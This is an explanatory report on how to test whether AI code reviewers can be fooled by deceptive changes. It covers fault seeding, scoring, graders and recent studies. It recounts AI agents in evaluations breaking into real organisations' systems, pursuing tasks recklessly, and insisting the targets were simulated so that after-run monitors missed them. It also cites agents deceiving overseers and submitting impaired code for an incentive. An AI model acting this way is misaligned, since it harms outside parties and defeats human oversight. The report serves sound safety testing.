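The institute has since begun building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its testers must now justify internet access rather than have it by default. It is adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and more checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also wants testers to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do in that case.

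### Test environments wrongly believed to be sealed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI opened its internet connection deliberately, whereas Anthropic believed its own was closed. Anthropic learned that it was open after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

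In all three incidents, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything. One got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. Another published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

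Anthropic first judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, since Claude had kept describing what it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic (2026) later revised this judgment. Researchers re-ran parts of the incident involving Mythos 5 with different evidence in front of the model. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

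A code-review test could go wrong in the same way. The library's testers might copy its booking program and tell an agent to get a faulty change approved, but the copy may still contain the real maintainers' email addresses and a link to the live website. An agent told that everyone is fictional might write to those maintainers, and with an open internet connection its messages would reach them. The more firmly the instructions describe the test as a simulation, the more easily the agent may dismiss signs that it isn't one.

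Even a thorough search after the fact can miss a leak. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while preparing records for an outside investigation by METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and the search found nothing else as serious.

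### What to settle before a test starts

A commissioner should ask who could receive a deceptive change or message, and who has agreed to that on their behalf. Ethics approval alone doesn't answer these questions, so what the testers told the ethics board is also worth reading. After the Minnesota case, the conference announced its own ethics committee, which could reject papers that a university board had already cleared. The people at risk may also include the software's users. The conference's committee never agreed on whether the kernel maintainers were research subjects, but it was certain that the experiment had violated other people's autonomy.

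The conference also criticised the Minnesota researchers for not debriefing the maintainers. Testers should decide beforehand who will explain the deception to the reviewers, and how soon. They should also let reviewers withdraw, a right that one participant in the LWN discussion traced to the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind US rules for research on people. A debriefing should include a complete list of the planted changes and proof that the testers have removed them. If the kernel's maintainers had received such a list in 2020 and trusted it, they might not have had to recheck hundreds of honest changes.

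Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment by every available route. A contractor's assurance is not enough, since both Anthropic and Irregular did not know their machines were online. If the agent needs outside software, the testers can consider supplying it in advance. They should also replace real names and addresses in the copied project.

The agent's instructions should state which accounts, people and systems it may contact. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did. When researchers re-ran one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 responded far less to signs that its target was real, so instructions can only supplement a closed network.

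A person or program also needs to monitor the test while it runs. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, but staff noticed them only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. In Anthropic's incidents, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which is too long to wait before checking what an agent did.

The monitor should also check whom the agent is actually contacting, because an agent playing a deceiver may sincerely describe everyone it meets as fictional. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the kind of behaviour in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which examined the models' reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

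The testers should agree in writing on what will end the test and who can end it. Two obvious triggers are a message to anyone outside the agreed group and a planted change about to reach real users. One agent's misconduct may justify stopping every run. In AISI's evaluation, an agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert and isolated the machines.

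Testers can't count on the agent to stop by itself. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran the episode. The agent should at least have a way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Finally, testers should prepare a list of whom to tell if something escapes. Outsiders may not find out on their own. Anthropic's first report covered three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and sent its notices on the 27th, but was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its report on the 30th. AISI told GitHub before going public, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had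 dealt with. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. Testers who plan to use a public platform should therefore check its terms and find out whom to contact there before they create the first account.

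## Planting known faults and scoring the result

Testers who plant faults in code know which ones the reviewers should find, so they can check the reviewers' findings against that list. Without such a list, more than 80 developers had to recheck old patches to learn how many faulty changes from the University of Minnesota had got past the Linux kernel's reviewers. Testers still need to calculate a percentage score carefully, because it depends heavily on which faults they planted and which runs they count.

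### Harlan Mills and the bugs that remain

Programmers planted bugs long before AI reviewers existed. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in a program to keep the person debugging it from becoming overconfident. Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors to estimate how many bugs a program still had, a method known as fault seeding. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, traces the method to a report Mills wrote in 1972.

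One member of a team plants S faults in a program, and the others search it without knowing which faults are planted. They find s of the planted faults and also n natural ones, out of an unknown total of N. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the searchers should have found about the same share of each:

*s* / *S* = *n* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *nS* / *s*

Suppose a team plants 20 faults, and the searchers find 15 of them along with 30 natural faults. The estimated total of natural faults is then 30 × 20 / 15, or 40, so about 10 have not been found.

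*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (Polytechnic Institute of New York, 1977) explains that the arithmetic comes from wildlife surveys. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch carries the mark. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the searchers had found 14 planted faults instead of 15, the estimate of what remains would rise from 10 to 13. In one of the 1977 report's examples, searchers find 4 of 25 planted faults and 21 natural ones. The best estimate is 131 natural faults in total, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 63 to 303.

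The formula has limited use in a test of deception because it estimates the number of ordinary bugs in a program, not the number of malicious changes people have submitted to it. Testers mostly want the share of planted faults that the reviewers found, which is 75% here. But that share, too, indicates how well reviewers find other faults only if the planted ones are about as hard to find.

### Whether planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones

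Pfleeger points out that nobody knows what a program's typical faults are before finding them, which makes it difficult to plant typical ones. Records from similar past projects can help. Another option is to plant nothing and have two groups search the program independently. If one group finds 25 faults, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the first group found half of the second group's faults. Presumably its 25 faults are also half of all the faults in the program, so the estimated total is 50.

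The Polytechnic Institute of New York report notes that groups using different techniques will find fewer of the same faults, which makes that method's estimate too high. If some faults are hard for everyone, both groups find mainly the easy ones, and the estimate is too low. Two AI reviewers that miss the same faults would probably also make the estimate too low.

Experiments disagree about whether planted faults are easier or harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, ran thousands of random sets of automated tests on eight programs. Faults that people had written by hand to be realistic were harder to detect than real ones. Mutants, which a tool makes by altering one piece of code, were about as hard to detect as real faults. The comparison between handwritten and real faults is indirect, because the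 real faults all came from one program and the handwritten ones from seven much smaller programs.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that planted bugs were easier to detect than natural ones for fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Neither study involved reviewers reading code.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer hardware. For each of 42 designs, twelve models reviewed one version with a mutation and another with a real mistake that a language model had made while writing the code. They missed 9 of 504 mutations and 28 of 504 real mistakes. From these results, Mills's formula would predict about 9 missed real mistakes, about a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests that a mutation often changes a single visible symbol, while a language model's mistake sits in code that the model wrote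 to look right.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer misses faults or reports false ones. The best of the five models scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. Much of the gap may come from the length of the changes and the way the real bugs were labelled. The typical planted change was 5 lines long, while the typical real one was 117. The researchers labelled the real bugs automatically, from the lines that developers had changed to fix them. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had chosen the issues to find, the same model scored 0.364.

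No single correction factor would fit all these results, so a catch rate means little unless the testers also say where their faults came from. Newer methods are designed to produce more natural faults. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to put the kinds of bugs developers have fixed into working code. Its results suggest that these bugs reflect real development better than bugs a model inserts when told to.

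*BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of each planted bug from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with invented comments to justify it, and bugs rated 5 resemble subtle, honest mistakes. A careful saboteur would presumably prefer bugs rated 5, since they are easier to explain away. A high catch rate on bugs rated 1 would therefore be weak evidence that the review could stop a careful saboteur.

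### Confirming that a planted fault is real

Attempts to plant a fault sometimes fail. The Minnesota researchers found that one of their "flawed" patches was valid. The usual check is to run the same test on the sound and faulty versions of a change, and to keep the pair only if the sound version passes and the faulty one fails. For the library, the test would create a member with ten reservations and try to book an eleventh. If the testers want to measure the reviewers, they should keep this test out of the project's own automated tests, which would otherwise stop the faulty change.

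Code can fail a test even when it has no fault. Mahmud later found that in six of the 120 pairs that had passed this check, the "buggy" version worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator that ran the tests. Those six pairs, 5% of the total, accounted for 59 of the 118 faults that the reviewers had apparently missed, which doubled the number of misses.

Some mutations do not change what a program does. Andrews and colleagues assumed that a mutant was harmless if none of their tests detected it, and admitted that this might not always be true. No automatic method can determine for every program whether a mutation changes its behavior. In a code-review test, a fault should not count as missed if nobody can demonstrate its effect.

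The sound versions need checking too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) assumed that its code had no vulnerabilities before the researchers added some. It therefore penalized a model for a false alarm when the model found a vulnerability that was already there. To avoid this, someone can read each objection to a supposedly sound change before scoring it. Mahmud did so for the one hardware module that all twelve reviewers got wrong, and found that the "correct" code did not match the specification.

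Finally, the code shouldn't contain clues that reveal a planted fault. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. *Beyond Single Bugs* warns that a sudden change in coding style around a planted fault may also help a model spot it.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and rare malice

The catch rate is the share of valid planted faults that the review stops. It needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes that the review wrongly flags, because a reviewer that rejects every change has a perfect catch rate. One model in Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1, missed only 2% of the faulty modules but rejected 59% of the correct ones.

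A maintainer can't tell from either rate how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common malicious changes are. In this invented example, a project receives 10,000 changes, of which 10 are malicious and the rest are sound. The reviewer catches 90% of the malicious changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Malicious | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 500 | About 509 |
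| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,490 | About 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 509 flags, or fewer than 2 in 100, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100 sound changes.

A test can easily hide this problem. If the same reviewer sees 100 malicious and 100 sound changes, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 5, so 95% of its flags are correct. The reviewer is no better than before, but malicious changes now make up half of what it sees. Testers need plenty of faulty changes to measure the catch rate, so they can't make malice as rare as it is in real life. They can still use the two rates to work out how many flags would be correct in a real project. (Rare faults may also change how carefully people read.)

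### Refusals, invalid runs and the denominator

The score depends on which runs the testers count, as another invented example shows. They assign 100 runs to an AI agent that is supposed to submit a faulty change and lie about it. The agent refuses in 20 runs, and another 10 are invalid, perhaps because the software crashed or the planted fault turned out to be harmless. In the remaining 70, a valid deceptive change reaches the reviewers, and 14 pass review.

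The testers could report that 14% of the changes passed (14 of 100) or that 20% did (14 of 70). The 20% figure measures how often the review fails to catch a valid deceptive change, so the catch rate is 80%. The 14% figure measures how often giving this agent this task ends with a faulty change accepted. It could interest someone who wants to know how much damage a particular model might do in a dishonest person's hands.

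The 14% figure is a misleading measure of the review because it counts the agent's refusals as successes for the reviewers. If the testers switched to an agent that never refused, the figure could rise to 18% without any change in the review. Subtracting 14 from 100 and claiming that the review stopped 86% of the attacks would be even worse, since 30 of those runs never tested the review.

The 20% figure can also mislead. If the agent refused to tell the most blatant lies, the 70 valid runs contain mostly milder ones, and the figure may not apply to the blatant ones. Testers should therefore publish all the counts. They should also write down what makes a run invalid before they see any results, or they may be tempted to find reasons to exclude runs with embarrassing outcomes.

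Careful projects can use different denominators within one report. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of how safely AI agents behave, run by government bodies from nine participants, including Singapore and the UK. Human assessors could mark a run "NA" if, for instance, a technical failure made it impossible to judge. By the report's definitions, NA runs count in the denominator of the agents' pass rate but not in the denominator of the disagreement rate between human and AI graders. A technical failure marked NA therefore lowers an agent's pass rate, even though nobody could tell whether the agent was safe.

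### Comparing the same change with and without the lie

The effect of the deception is the difference between the catch rate with deceptive pull request descriptions and the catch rate in the comparison arm, where the descriptions are honest. A catch rate of 80% under deception doesn't show on its own that the deception had any effect, because the reviewers might have missed the other 20% of faults even with honest descriptions.

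A reassuring lie might also make reviewers less likely to flag any change, faulty or not. Testers can check for this by attaching similar reassurance to some changes without faults. If reviewers raise fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer faults, they have become more lenient in general and may not have lost any ability to tell faulty code from sound code.

The comparison is most informative when each fault appears in both arms, because then neither arm can benefit from an easier set of faults. This is simple with AI reviewers, since a fresh session has no memory of the earlier one. A person who has seen the fault once would recognise it, so testers have to show the two versions to different people.

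In a paired comparison, only the faults that the reviewer catches one time and misses the other help show whether the lie has an effect. If it has none, the reviewer should catch about half of these faults only with the lie and half only without it. McNemar's test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

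### The misleading-comments study of February 2026

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, used this method to test whether misleading comments make AI reviewers miss security flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one known flaw, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments, which don't affect how the code runs. The main comparison was between versions with no comments and versions with comments meant to hide the flaw. In the table, "lost" flaws are those the model caught without comments but missed with them, and "gained" flaws are the reverse.

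| Model | Caught without comments | Caught with misleading comments | Lost | Gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
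| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

None of the eight differences is significant, and three models caught more flaws with the misleading comments. This is good evidence against a large effect. A small one remains possible, because if the comments had made a model miss five more flaws and catch no new ones, the p-value would still have been 0.063. Sonar Pro also had only 75 usable pairs because many of its runs ended in errors.

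Thornton calls 14 of the commercial models' misses "induced" by the comments. These are the flaws in the "lost" column for the first five models. But the same models also gained 13 flaws, so most or all of the 14 losses could be ordinary variation between runs. Counting only the losses could therefore overstate the deception's effect.

The study also tested three more elaborate kinds of misleading comment, but Thornton added them only to the first 30 of the 100 pieces of code. None of those 30 were in Java, the language in which the models caught the fewest flaws. The models' higher scores with these comments are therefore not evidence that suspicious comments put reviewers on their guard. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 100% of the flaws with the elaborate comments, compared with 93% across all 100 pieces without comments, but it had also caught every flaw in the first 30 without comments.

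Thornton noticed the problem and concluded that the choice of samples explained most of the apparent improvement. Across the commercial models, the catch rate without comments was 98.0% on the first 30 samples and 90.5% on the other 70. The first 30 samples also left almost no room for improvement, so they couldn't have shown much benefit from the comments even if there was one.

The choice of samples may also have made one of the four defences Thornton tested look more effective than it is. Giving the models the findings of static analysis tools, which scan code for known problems without running it, raised the catch rate to 96.9%, the best result of the four. But Thornton had used such tools to confirm that they could detect every flaw in the study. Real projects can contain flaws that these tools miss, so the defence would probably help less there.

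### Repeated runs and perfect scores

Thornton ran each combination once, reasoning that the leading models' verdicts hardly vary from run to run. That may be true of them, but Llama's results differed between the commented and uncommented code for 23 of the 100 flaws, almost equally often in each direction. The comments may have helped with some flaws and hurt with others, or Llama may be inconsistent from run to run. Running the uncommented code twice would have shown how often Llama's verdict changes on identical code.

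Repeated runs can't replace a wider range of faults. Mahmud had three commercial models review the same hardware modules five times each, and all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. A model that misses a fault once will usually miss it again, so a fifth review of that fault adds little.

Reviewers who catch the planted fault in all 60 of 60 independent trials may still have a miss rate above zero. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The upper bound on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 5%. When reviewers miss no faults, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

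This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 60 trials are six faults with ten runs each, and the ten runs nearly always agree, the evidence is closer to six trials than to 60. With no misses in six trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 39%. Both bounds apply only to faults and lies like those in the test, not to a dishonest author who tries something different.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

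A reviewer can stop a faulty change without noticing the fault. In the library's case, a reviewer might send the pull request back because the help page still gives the limit as five. The author then updates the help page and resubmits the change with the fault still in it. A test that ends at the first rejection would count that rejection as a catch.

Mahmud checked how often AI reviewers rejected faulty modules for the wrong reason by examining the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. In 94% of them, the reviewer had named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the problem in only 41%. In one case, two models rejected a module with a faulty reset signal, but they objected to a legal piece of code and neither mentioned the reset.

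It therefore helps to report both how often reviewers reject deceptive changes and how often they identify the planted fault. In the earlier example, the reviewers stopped 56 of 70 deceptive changes, a catch rate of 80%. If only 42 of those rejections named the planted fault, the identification rate would be 60%. The catch rate describes only that attempt, and the identification rate is probably a better guide to what would happen if the author tried again.

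A person or a program has to decide whether a review comment names the fault. Thornton used a list of keywords for each flaw and counted a catch if any of them appeared in the model's response. In a check of 74 responses, one of 14 to the elaborate comments had merely repeated words from the comment, and one of 11 without a keyword had described the flaw in other words. Repeated words can add false catches only to the versions with comments, which could hide some of the harm the comments did. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply to every version, but that doesn't quite hold for this kind of error.

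### When an AI grader keeps the score

Testers with thousands of review comments to score often use another language model as the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the grader's mistakes can distort the result in either direction. For example, a grader might accept 90% of the comments that correctly identify the fault, but also 30% of those that don't. If reviewers actually identify half the faults, the measured rate will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. If they identify 90%, the measured rate will be 84%. These errors make poor reviewers look better than they are and good ones look worse, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

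Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake:

true share = (reported share − wrongly accepted share) / (correctly recognised share − wrongly accepted share)

In the first case, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) recovers the true 50%. People have to score some of the comments themselves to estimate the grader's error rates, and a small sample leaves those estimates quite uncertain. With 200 human-scored comments, half of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about nine percentage points either side of the 50%, however many comments the AI grades. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends publishing both the grader's error rates, measured against trusted labels.

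The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the deceptive runs and the comparison arm. They may not be, because a lie that fools the reviewer might also fool the grader into accepting or rejecting the wrong comments. Human-scored samples from both would show whether the rates differ.

AI graders make many mistakes on some tasks. In the exercise by Seah and colleagues, one AI grader disagreed with human assessors in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for starting, but the AI graders sometimes passed it because it hadn't finished. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of private information, so the figures may not apply to code review, where a planted fault gives the grader something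 more definite to look for.

Mahmud's graders had that advantage, because they saw the faulty code, the correct code and the results of the failed test. They agreed with each other on 93% of the explanations. This figure overstates their agreement, because most explanations were correct and two graders who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.54. Each also favoured explanations from its own company's models, one by up to nine percentage points. Mahmud used a third model to settle disagreements and had a person check the 50 explanations that the graders had marked as false claims. The person agreed with 48 of them.

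*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that averaging repeated marks from one grader made them more stable but no more accurate. It also found that a new version of the same model could shift marks by up to 13% of the scale. A company comparing this year's review test with last year's could mistake such a shift for a change in its reviewers. The study suggests having the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of examples. In the study, a set of just 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts.

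## How AI reviewers perform with and without deception

AI reviewers miss many faults even when every author is honest. Several 2026 studies with no deceptive participants measured how often reviewers accept faulty code or reject sound code.

### Plausible but wrong changes

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the test closest to everyday review. It used 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming problems. The researchers used stricter tests and checked every label themselves, and classed 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. As far as anyone knows, the wrong changes were honest mistakes.

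Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Each reviewer had the problem report and the whole program. It could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access.

| Model | Effort | Wrong changes caught (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
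| Opus | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus | High | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet | High | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku | High | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

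(The counts treat 15 unusable reviews, out of 810, as rejections.)

The effort setting greatly affected how many wrong changes the reviewers caught. Haiku, the smallest model, caught more than twice as many at high effort as at low. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. Testers therefore need to use the same effort setting in their honest and deceptive runs.

Even the best of these reviewers only modestly raised the share of accepted code that was correct. The stricter tests reject about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's own tests, so 83% of those changes are correct before any review. Of the changes Opus would accept at medium effort, 91% would be correct.

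The catch rates may understate how well the reviewers did, because it isn't clear that all 55 changes were wrong. The stricter tests come from the official fix, and they sometimes check for behaviour that the problem report never asked for. A Claude model that examined the changes afterwards judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour in 32 cases and clearly required it in only 6. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those 6. Six cases are too few to say much, but the result suggests that some of the misses were reasonable decisions.

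In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong. It may have thought the defect was outside the task. Testers who plant a defect should make sure that it breaks a requirement the reviewer can see. They should also read the comments on accepted changes as well as rejected ones, because a reviewer that noticed the defect and still accepted the change needs a different remedy from one that missed it.

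Opus also knew many of the official fixes already. Given only a problem report, it reproduced 67% of the fix's lines, not counting those that appeared in the report. This knowledge didn't seem to help. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong changes for problems whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 31% where it remembered only part of the fix. Perhaps it accepted changes because they resembled the fix it remembered, or perhaps those problems were harder. Either way, results from a well-known open-source project are a poor guide to how a reviewer will perform on a company's private code.

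In a second study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), reviewers could hardly tell wrong code from correct code. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones that the same authors had written for the same requests. Seven of the models, including all four from the Claude family, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Depending on the model, reviewers judged both programs correctly in only 4–19% of the pairs.

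A reviewer's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate is a simple measure of how well it separates code it should flag from code it shouldn't. In *BOBA*, no model scored above 15 percentage points, while Opus at high effort scored 49 in the Django study. *BOBA* limits its conclusion to reviewers with the information supplied in its tests, and more context might have helped.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

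Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied wrongful rejections in more detail. They collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models, which could not run any code, whether the solutions met the written requirements. The first prompt required only a yes or no, the second also required an explanation, and the third required both, plus a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

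Some models became much harsher when they had to explain their verdict and repair the program as well as judge it. On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain and repair. The number of faulty programs it accepted fell from only 19 to almost none, while it wrongly rejected 267 more correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose much less, from 59% to 62%. Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain and harsher when it had to repair.

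The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations that AI reviewers gave for wrongful rejections. In nearly half, the reviewer claimed there was a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an example that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated.

These models are old by now. The newer Claude models in the Django study, which could run the code, wrongly rejected only 6–20% of the correct changes, but the tasks were also different, so it's hard to know what caused the lower rate. Instructions can probably still make a reviewer more lenient or stricter without making it better at telling good code from bad. If a team does badly in a deception test and tells its reviewer to be more suspicious, it should measure false alarms again as well as the catch rate.

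### Different concerns from human reviewers

AI reviewers also tend to raise different points from people. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned each of 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into an automated test that fails on the original code and passes once the comment has been addressed. An AI tool reviews the pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code according to the tool's comments, and the tests show how many of the human reviewers' points the revision has addressed.

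Claude Code's reviews led to passes on 32.1% of the tests, Devin's on 24.8%, PR-Agent's on 23.1% and Codex's on 20.1%. Reviews from at least one of the four led to passes on 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% by design, since the researchers kept only comments that the coding agent could act on successfully.

These figures are not catch rates. Two people examined 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful, so the tools were mostly making good points the human reviewers hadn't made. Most of the tests also inspect the text of the code instead of running it, and some require one particular fix. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to remove a length limit on a text field. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, and the revised code failed the test.

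### Faults that the code alone doesn't reveal

Some code is wrong only because it breaks a rule that appears nowhere in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested reviewers on such bugs in three small experiments, each with five planted bugs. Every reviewer looked at each bug five times, without a statement of what the code should do.

The first set contained textbook mistakes, and Claude caught all of them every time. The second contained mistakes that broke the conventions of particular trades, such as how insurers divide up a premium. Claude caught three of these in every review, caught a fourth in four out of five reviews, and never caught the fifth. The third set went to four reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon (whose reviewer runs on a Claude model). All four missed a breach of a medical coding rule in all 20 reviews. Google's Gemini caught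 an error in aviation fuel reserves every time, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers missed it every time. Claude also stated the wrong values as if they were the official rule.

In this third experiment, 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug gave the same result all five times. That agrees with Mahmud's finding on hardware code that repeated reviews of one fault add little.

Zietsman's automated checks, written from the relevant rules, caught all 15 bugs. But whoever wrote the checks already knew where the bugs were, which wouldn't be the case in a real project. The bugs were also chosen to test a theory about shared blind spots, so the results don't show how common such bugs are. Small mistakes in the set-up also had large effects. In the first run of the second experiment, descriptions in the code revealed the conventions, and Amazon's reviewer caught one bug five times, but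 only twice after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer.

A fault that the reviewer never catches is useless in a deception test, because a lie can't lower a catch rate that is already zero. Testers can easily screen out these faults by running the honest arm first and dropping any that no reviewer catches, as long as they report how many they dropped.

### Results with dishonest participants

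In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents planted security defects in 14 open-source programs, and three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of the 1,088 valid defects. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI overseer approved requests that it had grounds to reject. The approval rate rose by 31.2 percentage points when the requesting agent was instructed to deceive, 18.9 when it was instructed to persuade and 5.7 when it was instructed to coerce. In simulations from a 2025 workshop paper, *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, six of seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9–75.9% of attempts when they had an incentive to do so.

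The first result is much better than the 22–55% in the honest Django study, but the two studies used different kinds of faults, so the comparison doesn't show that dishonesty makes faults easier to catch. Each fault in *CyberDual* had to cause a crash that a grader could reproduce, and the reviewers had instructions to look for security defects. Many of the Django faults were subtle departures from behaviour that the problem report may not have required. *CyberDual* also gave reviewers no credit for rejecting a change unless they repaired the fault.

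*Inter-Agent Influence* does have a comparison arm, so it is more informative about the effect of a lie, but its figures pool code review with two other settings. They probably also overstate the effect somewhat, because a baseline run ended at the overseer's first decision, while a run with a dishonest agent continued after a rejection and gave the overseer more chances to approve. Giving an honest author the same number of chances would show how much of the rise in approvals comes from persistence alone.

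Thornton's February study found no significant effect of misleading comments, but those comments were fixed and the reviewer had nobody to argue with. This result is compatible with the finding above if reviewers cope well with fixed false comments and less well with an author who can reply. As far as these studies show, no one has tested that directly on the same set of faults.

The workshop result is about authors and doesn't include a catch rate. It is still some evidence that a model may cheat without being told to, though the incentive in the simulation might not resemble any that models encounter in real use.

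### A second model's opinion

One way to address an AI reviewer's blind spots is to add a reviewer from another company. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

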